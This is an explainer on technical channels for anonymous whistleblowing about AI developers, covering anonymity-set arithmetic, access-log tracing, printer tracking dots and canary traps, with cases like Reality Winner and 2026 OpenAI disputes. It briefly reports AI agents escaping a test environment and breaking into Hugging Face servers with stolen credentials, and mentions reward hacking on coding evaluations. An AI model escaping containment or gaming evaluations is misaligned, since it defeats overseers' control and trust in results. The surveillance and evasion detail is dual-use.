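# Technical channels for anonymous disclosure of dangerous AI development practices

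## What an anonymous report has to hide, and from whom

Technical channels for anonymous disclosure are software and surrounding procedures that let someone report wrongdoing or danger without giving a name. In the AI industry, the people who might use them are current or former employees and contractors who know things about a developer's work that the public does not. On 4 June 2024, thirteen such people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments, including a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The letter does not define "verifiably", but the natural reading is that staff should be able to check the anonymity themselves rather than take the company's word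 for it.

Seven of the thirteen signed by name, and six of those seven had already left the company they were writing about. The other six signed as "Anonymous", including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

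The signatories complained that the law protects people who report illegal acts, when many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that in the United States, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them, that rules for private companies mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws require a legal violation. An engineer who thought a model might break out of its test environment might therefore have had no statute to protect them if they reported it. California and the European Union have since passed laws, and bills are before Congress, but people still want to speak anonymously. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources inside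 and outside the two companies.

Whistleblowers have some reason to fear retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm done to them for reporting. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020 and found that 57–67% suffered retaliation, with the range reflecting cases with missing information. The sample is small and leans towards famous, successful cases, so the figure is a poor guide to what an unknown engineer should expect.

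### Anonymous or confidential, and to whom

A report is confidential when the recipient knows who made it and promises not to tell. The usual condition, given in Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, is that nobody reveals the person's name without their consent. A report is anonymous when even the recipient does not know who made it. Mills's sources were probably confidential rather than anonymous, since journalists normally know whom they are quoting.

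A confidential reporter relies on the recipient's discretion and ability to withstand a court order or a burglary, while an anonymous reporter relies on having left no trace and is harder to contact with follow-up questions. CIRAS, a British safety-reporting service for transport workers, accepts only confidential reports because its analysts want to ask questions and pass back the company's answer. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* also warns that the recipient usually cannot reach an anonymous reporter again. Software can now reduce this problem by giving the reporter an anonymous mailbox, but the reporter has to come back to check it, and each visit is another chance for someone to notice.

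Reports go to the company itself (a hotline, a manager or the board), a regulator, a journalist, or a support organisation that advises insiders and may pass the concern on. Insiders often try more than one of these. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last ones went outside. If someone raises an issue at work under their own name in March and a newspaper prints it in June, they are an obvious suspect, and no outside channel can prevent that.

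### Counting the suspects

The anonymity set is the group of people who, on the evidence available, could each have made the report. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines it from the standpoint of a particular observer. The same report can leave a newspaper's readers with thousands of candidates and the manager of the person who made it with three.

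EFF, the American digital-rights group, explains how to measure the set in bits. Two equally likely candidates make one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling adds another. A reporter at a company with 4,000 equally likely candidates therefore starts with log₂ 4,000, or about 12, bits. A fact true of a fraction p of the candidates removes −log₂ p bits, so one that halves the set removes one bit.

Suppose that 500 of the 4,000 could open a certain project folder. Narrowing the suspects to those 500 removes 3 bits of anonymity. If 125 of them opened the folder in the month before the report, narrowing to that group removes another 2 bits. If only five of the 125 attended a meeting that the report describes, a further 4.6 bits are lost. That leaves five suspects, or about 2.3 bits, without anyone having broken any encryption.

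When facts about a person overlap, they reveal less together than the sum of what each reveals alone. EFF gives the example of a star sign, which reveals nothing new to someone who already knows the person's birthday. Similarly, if everybody at the meeting had to read the folder beforehand, the folder records add nothing to the attendance list.

Counting suspects can also overstate how well hidden the reporter is, because some suspects may be more likely than others. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed weighting the candidates by probability. Their measure is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that person i was the reporter. If one of the five suspects has an 80% probability and the others 5% each, the entropy is about 1.1 bits, roughly the same as for two equally likely suspects. An employer doesn't need certainty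 to act. An 80% probability may be enough for a dismissal, even though one in five such dismissals would fall on the wrong person.

In practice, the group of people who could have made a report is often tiny from the start. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the published cases of Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, and found that usually only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known the information. The paper contrasts these cases with the contractor Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which could at first have come from any of tens of thousands of technical staff.

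### Four ways of being traced

The first trace is the connection itself, which links a person or device to a recipient at a particular time. Much of this is metadata, or data about a message, such as its sender, time and size, rather than its content. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the intended reader can undo, hides the content but leaves much of the metadata exposed. Tor hides more of the metadata by relaying traffic through several computers, so that no single one can identify both who is connecting and what they are connecting to.

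A document can also reveal who leaked it. Many printers add faint identifying marks to each page, and files hold edit histories and author names. An employer may set a canary trap, giving each recipient a slightly different version of a text so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

The report's wording can also reveal who wrote it. Stylometry identifies an author from measurable writing habits, such as punctuation or the frequency of common words, and an employer can compare the report with years of each employee's messages.

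The last trace is what the report shows its author knew. Describing a particular test result, or a remark made in a particular room, points to the people who knew of it. An access log (a record of who opened, searched, copied or printed what, and when) can provide their names.

Encryption and relays protect the first of these but can do little for the rest, because they deliver the content unaltered, including the printer's marks, the favourite phrases and the detail from the meeting. Once the recipient publishes the material or sends it to the company for comment, the investigator can use these clues without knowing how the report was sent. Software can strip some hidden data or help to rephrase a text. Inside knowledge is harder to remove, since a report without specifics gives the recipient little to act on.

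Even an encrypted connection can expose the person using it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed the advice that newspapers gave to would-be sources and judged it hazardous. The *New York Times* recommended the encrypted messaging app Signal, among other channels, without explaining that using it can itself stand out. If six people had access to a document and only one of them ever uses Signal, an investigator who learns this has a clear suspect. Tor use can also stand out to anyone who monitors the source's network.

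*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a proposal for every employee to visit a building secured by an outside verifier, each for the same length of time, so that anyone with something to report does not stand out. This also prevents the developer from blocking or altering messages on the way. The cost grows with the workforce, and some firms in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees.

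### Who might be looking

The employer can usually see more than anyone else. It owns the laptops, the network and the document store, and it knows who attended which meeting. The methods at issue in OpenAI's 2026 leak investigations were checking access logs and tracing facts that few people knew. An employer cannot ordinarily read an encrypted message sent from a private phone at home, but it can ask others for help. In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter about a senior appointment, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written it. Personnel Today reported that the bank sought help from the US Postal Service. British regulators fined Staley £642,430. Sam Woods, the head of one of them, said in the Bank of England announcement that Staley's behaviour "fell below the standard we require". They could fine him because banking has regulators with rules on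 the matter.

A court can compel people outside the employer's control to hand over information. In 2025 OpenAI, then in litigation with Elon Musk, subpoenaed two nonprofits that had criticised it, Encode and The Midas Project. Their staff, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, said the demands covered communications with former OpenAI employees and, in The Midas Project's case, with journalists. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. The recipient of a subpoena can contest it, but a court can order a support organisation to produce any names it has kept, unless it never learned them in the first place.

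A state can also seize devices, prosecute, and compel telephone and internet companies to hand over records. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that the US government records the sender and destination of posted mail, so even a paper letter is less anonymous than it looks. Most reporters will never face an investigator with these powers, but one whose disclosure involves national security might.

A careless recipient can help an investigator identify the source. A journalist may show the company a document to check it, or may find secure tools too much trouble, as Glenn Greenwald did when Snowden first wrote to him. Only four of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied are known to have sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two later lost their anonymity.

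Even a careful regulator can expose a reporter. If an inspector arrives a week after a report, the company can guess that somebody reported. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, treat this as a problem in differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting what an output reveals about any single input. They compare two histories that differ only in whether one report arrived. Their guarantee is that any rule that uses the audit record to infer whether the report arrived has a hit rate at most δ above its false-alarm rate. Seeing the audits therefore improves the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2, which is five percentage points if δ is 0.1.

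Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious way to provide this guarantee, having the auditor sometimes ignore the reports and choose a company at random, is close to useless. With ten companies and δ at 0.1, the auditor would miss the most-reported company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if the choice were always random. Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports and audits the company with the highest resulting count. It works well when one company has far more reports than the others, which may be rare with a handful of AI developers and perhaps a few reports a year. The guarantee also covers only the choice of company to audit, so an inspector who asks for one particular file undoes the protection.

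### Why better software is not enough

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, set out to build a better tool for leaking and came to think that technology was a small part of the problem. They model whistleblowing as a game in which Alice has information about her boss and can take it to Duncan, a journalist who trusts her with probability w. If he publishes, the public may take her side, the boss's side or neither, and a regulator may or may not be strong enough to protect her. The boss's camp decides whether to spend resources on suppressing the story and on identifying her. Working backwards from the last decision, the researchers find that Alice should leak only if (1 − w)a + wE is positive, where a is her payoff if Duncan does not trust her and E is her expected payoff if he does. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the model can help organise the problem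 but cannot forecast outcomes.

It does show that encryption affects only a small part of the game. Better anonymity makes Alice harder to identify, but it doesn't strengthen the regulator, and it may lower w, because Duncan has to tell a real source from an impostor sent to discredit him. The paper points out that when women came forward about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in 2017, the change was in whether people would believe them, and no new software was involved.

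People can also change the rules of disclosure. Until about 2005, researchers who told a software company about a security flaw risked a lawsuit, so some published the flaws anonymously instead. The industry then settled on "responsible disclosure", in which the company gets a fixed time to repair the flaw before publication. The Right to Warn signatories offered a similar bargain, in which staff would be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and would then use that process first.

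### The developers' side

AI developers have good reasons to monitor what information leaves the company. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are most of what a thief would need to run a model without its maker's safeguards. User data includes private conversations. A training method may have been expensive to find but be short enough to write down in a paragraph. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that trade secrets should be protected and says that reporters should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

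Logs that can identify someone stealing a developer's secrets can also identify someone reporting dangerous practices, and both people can use the same encrypted upload channel. A strict limit on upload size could help a little by blocking a large model's weights, which are many millions of times larger than a warning of a few pages. It would not stop someone from leaking a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

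Anonymity also protects false accusers, and Staley believed that the Barclays letter was a malicious smear against a friend. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If they often did, companies would expect punishment whether or not they obeyed the rules, and would have less reason to obey them. This argument is sound about companies' incentives, but it leaves out the harm to employees who are wrongly named in an anonymous report, who can suffer during an investigation even if it clears them.

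## OpenAI's leak investigations in 2026: access logs and facts few people knew

An employer that wants to find out who spoke to a journalist can start with the published article, since it contains facts that a source must have known. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had automated part of this work. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security staff have a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages.

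### How the search works

When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to this version of ChatGPT. The system looks for files and Slack channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to each, which gives the team a list of possible sources to investigate.

The account comes from one unnamed person, whom The Information described as familiar with the matter. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and no case is publicly known. It is also unclear what is special about this version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers had recently described an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data and draws on Slack and Google Docs. The Decoder speculates that this agent could be used to find leakers.

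Investigators could always check where a fact appeared in writing and who could read it. Doing this by hand is slow and means asking colleagues, who then learn of the investigation. A language model can also match text by meaning. If an article says that staff caught a model "cheating on its exams", the matching Slack thread may be about "reward hacking on the coding evals", which a keyword search would miss. Paraphrasing a fact therefore does little to hide where it came from, although it may help against someone comparing writing styles. If a search takes minutes instead of days, a company can run one for every article, including those that did it little harm.

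The method can find only what somebody wrote down, so it misses a remark made over lunch unless a colleague later repeats it in a message. A Slack channel's member list shows who could have read something, which may be far more people than read it. If the model matches the article to the wrong document, the people with access to that document become suspects for no reason.

### Two lists and one name

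Suppose an article about a company of 4,000 people contains two facts that few people knew. The first was in a document that 60 people could open, and the second was in a Slack channel with 50 members. The employee who disclosed them had access to both. Of the other 3,999 employees, 59 could open the document and 49 were in the channel.

If access were random, so that being on one list made nobody more or less likely to be on the other, each of the 59 would have a 49 in 3,999 chance of being on the second list too. The expected number of other people on both lists is then

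59 × 49 / 3,999 ≈ 0.72

which is fewer than one. About 48% of the time there would be nobody else, and the reporter would be the only name left. In the bits of the previous section, the first fact removes 6.1 and the second 6.3, slightly more than the 12.0 that the reporter started with. A third fact, open to 100 people, would bring the expected number of others down to about 0.02.

The danger comes from publishing the two facts in the same article. Neither is much of a secret by itself, and a reporter might reasonably feel safe publishing a fact that sixty people know.

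But the calculation works only if the reporter was on both lists, and they may not have been. They may have heard one of the facts in a corridor, or the two facts may have come from different people. An article like Mills's has many sources, so an investigator who intersected the access lists for all its facts would be looking for a single source who doesn't exist.

The lists can still produce a name. Two random lists of 60 and 50 people in a company of 4,000 share 0.75 people on average, and they share exactly one person 36% of the time. An investigator would therefore find a single name 36% of the time if the reporter was not on both lists, and 48% of the time if the reporter was, so finding one is weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, an investigator who was 80% sure beforehand that the reporter was on both lists should be only 84% sure after finding exactly one name, though I expect most managers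 would feel much surer.

### When access follows teams

In practice, companies mostly grant access by team, so it is far from random. Suppose the 60 people who could open the document were a team of 40 and 20 managers, and the channel had the same 40 people plus ten from elsewhere. At least 40 people had access to both facts. Learning that the reporter knew the second fact narrows the suspects from 60 to about 40, which reveals 0.6 bits instead of the 6.3 it would reveal if access were random. A reporter who takes every fact from their own team's work reveals little beyond which team they are on.

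Facts from two different teams can reveal much more about who the source is. If the document belongs to the evaluations team and the channel to the lawyers, most people have access to only one. The few whose jobs require both might include a project manager, an executive's assistant and the lawyer who reviews safety reports. Safety staff may be more exposed than most because their work often involves other teams.

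Timing can undo the protection that a team gives, because an access log shows who opened a file and when. Suppose each member of the team of 40 has a 10% chance of opening both the document and the channel for ordinary reasons in any given week. If the reporter opened both in the week before the article, about four innocent colleagues will have done the same, and the suspects fall from 40 to about five. Searches can narrow the list further. If only 2% of the team would normally search for the document by name in a given week, and the reporter did so, the expected number of innocent colleagues who also did is 0.8, which is almost as bad for the reporter as random access.

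The investigator has to know which week to look at, though, and journalists may work on a story for months. If the investigator widens the window to 13 weeks, and each week is independent of the others, about 75% of the team will have opened both places at least once, which leaves about 30 suspects.

Someone who already knew the facts from their daily work may leave no unusual entry in the access logs. The people most at risk are careful witnesses who reopen the file shortly before writing their report to check the date and the figures.

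### What work devices and AI assistants record

An employer that manages its staff's laptops can record which files they open or copy, which websites they visit, which programs they install and when they plug in a USB drive. Online document services also record views and edits, and employers may have print logs and canary traps. Search histories can be worse for a reporter than records of opened files. Someone might open a file because a colleague sent a link, but searching for the title of a test report shows that they wanted that report.

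An AI assistant's logs often show why someone wanted information, because people type whole questions and explain why they are asking. An employee who asks the company's assistant whether the confidentiality policy allows them to contact a regulator about a failed safety test has created a single record of the subject, their intention and the date. If they ask it to summarise every discussion of the test, the assistant may also open dozens of files under their name, including some they would never have opened themselves.

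Employees of an AI developer can avoid the company laptop by using a private chatbot account at home, but their employer may be the chatbot's provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how scammers used ChatGPT to write messages to their victims, which shows that the company can examine an account's requests. The report does not show that OpenAI reads its employees' private chats to find leakers, which privacy law or the company's own rules may forbid, but employees have no easy way to check.

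### The hidden recorder

A criminal case from October 2026 shows in unusual detail how such records fit together, though it is not a whistleblowing case. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on or about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

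After a listening device was found in one of its conference rooms, OpenAI said it had "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from" and had identified the employee who planted it (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI did not explain how.

The evidence in the FBI's affidavit is more ordinary. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that the conference room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room on ten days in September. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software, he was nearby from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. By 5 October the room had a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television that day. He also left a bag in a printer room that day, and security staff found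 his wallet, his ID and a second recording board in it.

A wallet and an ID card are enough to identify almost anyone without a language model. The models may have flagged the engineer early on, so that the company knew whom to watch, or they may have added little to the camera footage. OpenAI's statement is too short to tell which.

The chatbot evidence is closer to a reporter's situation. Prosecutors allege that about six weeks earlier the engineer asked OpenAI's internal assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that he allegedly asked about building addresses and calendars. A new employee might ask any of these questions, but together, after someone had found a microphone behind a television, they looked like planning.

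Then, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife to design a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. Gioino reports that this account shared unique identifiers and internet addresses with the engineer's own, and that the chatbot referred to his personal account. The complaint does not charge his wife, and it is not publicly known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If the allegation is right, using a relative's account did not prevent the prompts from being traced to him. Someone who drafts a disclosure on a partner's account, over the same home connection, could leave the same kind of link, although an employer would normally need the provider's cooperation or a court order to see it.

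No court has tested these allegations. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A judge had already ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). OpenAI's forensic examiners could not recover or decrypt any file from the memory card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded a conversation.

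The case is a poor guide to how often a company would catch a careful reporter. Someone who hides a device has to enter a building and come back for it, while someone who reports from memory may never need to. The FBI also had a crime to investigate, which gave it powers that an employer lacks. The order of events is still relevant to reporters. The company's staff found the device first, and the old queries became useful afterwards, so an employee's searches in August can matter in October even if nobody was watching at the time. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the prompts had alerted it earlier, and had received no answer when the article appeared.

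### The three dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, in the same week that staff found the recorder, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not say what information or which organisation was involved. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the network its investigation had confirmed the breach and uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

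By their own account, the three dealt with outsiders under their own names, as part of their jobs. An anonymous channel would not have helped them, because the dispute is about what they had permission to do.

Part of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

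How much METR was supposed to see was already controversial. A letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the *New York Times*, complained that OpenAI had set the terms of the inquiry and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. METR's report, which Representative Casar's office cites in a letter to the company, has the words "brief independent investigation" in its title. When a company limits what an evaluator may see, its contact person has to decide in every conversation whether an answer falls within the limits. OpenAI has not published what Korbak shared, so outsiders can't tell whether he judged this well.

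Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support AI whistleblowers, and the commentary argues the researchers' side.

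Wang's case centers on one email, an executive's message that she says she opened by accident. She says she still had access to it because of an IT error by OpenAI, and that she reported this within minutes. An access log would show the same entry whether she opened the message by accident or on purpose, but the times might help her. If, for example, the log shows that she opened the email at 10:02 and her report arrived at 10:06, that would support her claim that she reported it quickly. OpenAI presumably has both times but has made neither public.

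Her account also shows a weakness in intersecting lists. An investigator who used the list of intended recipients of executive email would have missed her, while one who used the actual permissions would have found her and anyone else affected by the same error. OpenAI has not mentioned the ChatGPT search tool in its public statements about the dismissals, and there is no public evidence that investigators used it.

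The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied exceeding their job mandates and wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

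I don't think an outsider can decide between these accounts. Sharing confidential material without permission is a normal reason to dismiss someone, and a company might have to withhold the details to protect that material. But a company that wanted to punish inconvenient safety work could give the same explanation. An independent body with access to the logs and the messages could probably settle much of the dispute quickly.

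### Security and its price

AI developers need access logs to protect their trade secrets and their users' privacy and anonymity. In March 2024 the Department of Justice announced an indictment that accused a man of moving AI trade secrets from Google's network to his personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes an alleged scheme to look up Twitter users' private information and pass it to Saudi officials. Chatbot companies hold material at least as private as anything on Twitter, and they would struggle to detect or prove such a scheme without a record of which employee opened which account.

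These cases support keeping logs, but they offer less support for the search that OpenAI reportedly runs. That search starts from a published article, and spies don't usually publish what they take, so it will mostly find people who talk to journalists. Some of them will have leaked product plans and others will have described a danger, and the company running the search decides which kind of source it has found.

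Deleting records sooner would protect reporters but somewhat weaken security. In the recorder case, the alleged questions about meeting rooms came about six weeks before the other events, so a company that deleted its assistant's history after 30 days would have had no record of them. Restricting who may search the records seems more promising to me. A company could keep its logs for a year, use automatic alarms to detect large transfers, and require approval from someone outside management before anyone compares a news article with employees' messages. It could also log the investigators' own searches, so that an auditor could later check whether they had been looking for thieves or critics. A board could still ignore these restrictions, but there would be evidence that it had.

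It is not known how much the logging discourages reports. Three people whom OpenAI had just dismissed said its staff are now afraid to speak, but they were talking about the firings, not the search tool. Surveillance can still deter people without catching anyone, because an employee who has read about the tool can't tell whether it works and would suffer the consequences of guessing wrong.

### What a reporter can choose to leave out

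Someone making a disclosure can't alter the access logs but can choose which facts to include. Suppose an engineer wants to disclose that a model broke out of its test environment on 12 May, and that the head of security then told two colleagues to leave this out of the published safety report. If 60 people knew of the escape, mentioning it leaves 60 suspects. Quoting the conversation leaves only the three people who took part, or perhaps a few more if one of them talked. The engineer could instead say that a model broke out during the spring and that the safety report omits it. This keeps most of the warning, and anyone can check the omission by reading the safety report, but it loses the evidence that the omission was deliberate, which may be what a regulator or an editor most needs to know.

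The engineer could also give the recipient the full account and ask them to publish only a general version, which would leave the company fewer details to trace from the article. This protection lasts only as long as the recipient keeps the details from the company. In place of some details, the engineer can tell the recipient where to look. A regulator that learns the May test results are worth examining can request a whole year of results, which reveals less than requesting one file.

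It helps to use facts from one's own team and to leave out those that add colour but no evidence, since each extra fact gives the investigator another list of people who knew it to compare with the others. Waiting can also help, if the danger allows it, because the investigator then has to search a longer period. Inventing a false detail to mislead the investigator would be a serious mistake, because the company could disprove it and use it to discredit everything else, or it could point to an innocent colleague.

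Leaving facts out of a disclosure doesn't erase the reporter's earlier searches from the server logs. The reporter also has to guess how many people could be linked to each fact. A document that everyone in research may open looks safe to mention, but perhaps only four people ever opened it. The security team can look up that number. The reporter usually can't, and opening the document's sharing settings to check may also be logged.

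## The Reality Winner case: marks and hidden data in documents

A document is better evidence than a description of one, but it can carry marks that lead back to whoever copied it. The best-known case is Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems and mailed it anonymously to the news site The Intercept. She pleaded guilty and spent four years in federal prison, according to The Record's *In touch with Reality Winner*. The FBI's account doesn't mention the tiny yellow printer dots that many people believe gave her away.

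### How the FBI found her

Two sworn statements by the FBI agent Justin Garrick, *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017) and *Criminal Complaint* (2017), describe the investigation. On 24 May a journalist at The Intercept texted photographs of the document to a government contractor he knew and asked whether it was real. He added that it had come by post from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor thought it was a fake. On 30 May The Intercept contacted the agency and gave it a copy.

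Agency staff noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Their records showed that six people had printed it. They searched those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had had email contact with The Intercept.

Those emails had nothing to do with the leak. Garrick dates them to 30 and 31 March, five weeks before the report existed. Winner apparently sent them from her personal Gmail account to ask for podcast transcripts. In a large workforce, such an email would not identify anyone. Suppose 1% of staff had emailed The Intercept from a work computer, and 20% of people who leak to it had done so. Among 4,000 employees, the email would raise the probability that its sender was the source from 0.025% to about 0.5%. Among six employees, if none of the other five had written, it would raise the probability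 from 17% to about 83%.

The agency's records also showed that Winner had searched for the report and printed it on 9 May, that it was unrelated to her job, and that she had printed no other intelligence report that month. When Garrick spoke to her on 3 June, two days before the story appeared, she admitted printing and mailing it.

The Intercept (2020) acknowledged mistakes but called the suggestion that they had led to Winner's arrest "untrue". It has a point, because the print records and emails already existed, and the agency would have recognised its report once the story came out. But the creased copy directed investigators to the people who had printed the report, who may have been far fewer than those who had read it, and the postmark indicated a town. The Intercept also gave investigators several days to work before it published the article.

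### What the dots could have shown

Most colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to every page. After The Intercept published its scan, the security blog Errata Security (2017) enlarged the white space and showed how to read the pattern. The dots encoded a printer's serial number and a time, 6:20 on 9 May 2017, the day the FBI says Winner printed the report. Someone with the NSA's print log could have used this to identify one of the six without looking at any emails.

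Investigators may have used the dots to identify Winner, since Garrick wrote that his statements left out some of what he knew. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) repeated the report that the dots had identified her but offered no evidence. Fortune (2017) judged the traces on her work computer a far bigger giveaway than the dots.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the code for one family of Xerox printers. The printer repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows across the page. The top row and the leftmost column are used to detect errors. Each of the other 14 columns holds a number in binary, with rows worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it can hold any two decimal digits. The serial number 00654321 takes four columns, for 00, 65, 43 and 21, and other columns hold the date and time.

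The 20 in 6:20, for example, is 16 + 4, so its column has dots in those two rows. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a third in the top row. Each row below the top one must also contain an odd number. If a reader misses one dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the missing dot is where they cross.

The dots identify the printer and the minute of printing, and an employer needs a print log to link these to a person. Researchers at TU Dresden examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found previously undescribed patterns, so a page may still carry a code even if EFF's method finds nothing. According to the documentation for their free tool, *Deda*, black-and-white and inkjet pages may have no dots.

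### Printers that keep a copy

A print log usually records the user, the file name and the time, but some systems keep far more. The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) describes an optional feature of the office software PaperCut that saves an image of every page printed. Users may not know it is on.

That article concerns Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor. A grand jury indicted him in January 2026 for passing classified information to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). In Johnson's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026), the FBI alleges that on 28 October 2025 he took screenshots of a top-secret report, pasted them into a Word file called "Document1" and printed it. The generic file name would not have revealed the contents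 to someone reading an ordinary log, but his employer could retrieve the pages themselves.

One of the screenshots cut off part of the report and made one of its four closing bullet points illegible. Three days later, the *Washington Post* quoted the other three. A journalist with the whole report who picked three points at random would have left out that one a quarter of the time, so the match provides only two bits of evidence that the *Post* worked from the screenshot. Still, no file-cleaning software would have found this mark, because it was in what the article left out.

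### What files carry

A Word file can contain its author's name, edit history, comments and deleted text. Errata Security notes that opening an Office document and accidentally saving it can add the leaker's own details. A PDF with black bars over the secret parts may still contain the words underneath. A phone photograph can include the phone's model, the time and the coordinates. *Vice* once revealed the location of the fugitive software entrepreneur John McAfee by publishing a picture with its coordinates intact.

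Screenshots usually carry less hidden data, but they can show details that the person taking them doesn't notice, such as an account picture, open tabs, a clock or unread messages. Some document viewers also overlay the reader's name or email address on the page, sometimes too faintly to see without raising the contrast.

### The canary trap

An employer can also plant marks deliberately. Suppose an AI developer with 4,000 employees writes a memo and finds 12 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start". The number of possible versions is

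2¹² = 4,096

which is enough to give each employee a different one. A leaked copy with all 12 places intact matches one person. If a newspaper quotes a passage containing five of them, about 4,000 / 2⁵ = 125 people match.

Two employees who compare their copies will find about six places where the wording differs, and they can mix the wordings there. The six places where the copies match still narrow the suspects to about 63.

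With only 12 places, the trap can also point to the wrong person. Of the 4,096 versions, 4,000 belong to employees, so if a journalist changes "begin" to "start", the result almost certainly matches an innocent colleague's copy. A careful company would use more places. With 24, there are 16.8 million versions, and only about one in 4,200 belongs to an employee. Even a perfect match shows only whose copy was leaked, because someone else may have photographed that employee's screen.

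A document can be marked without changing its words. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in October 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending staff apparently identical emails with either one or two spaces between sentences. Thirteen sentences have 12 gaps, enough for the same 4,096 versions. A company can also insert characters that have no width on the screen, or replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Copying and pasting the text usually preserves these characters.

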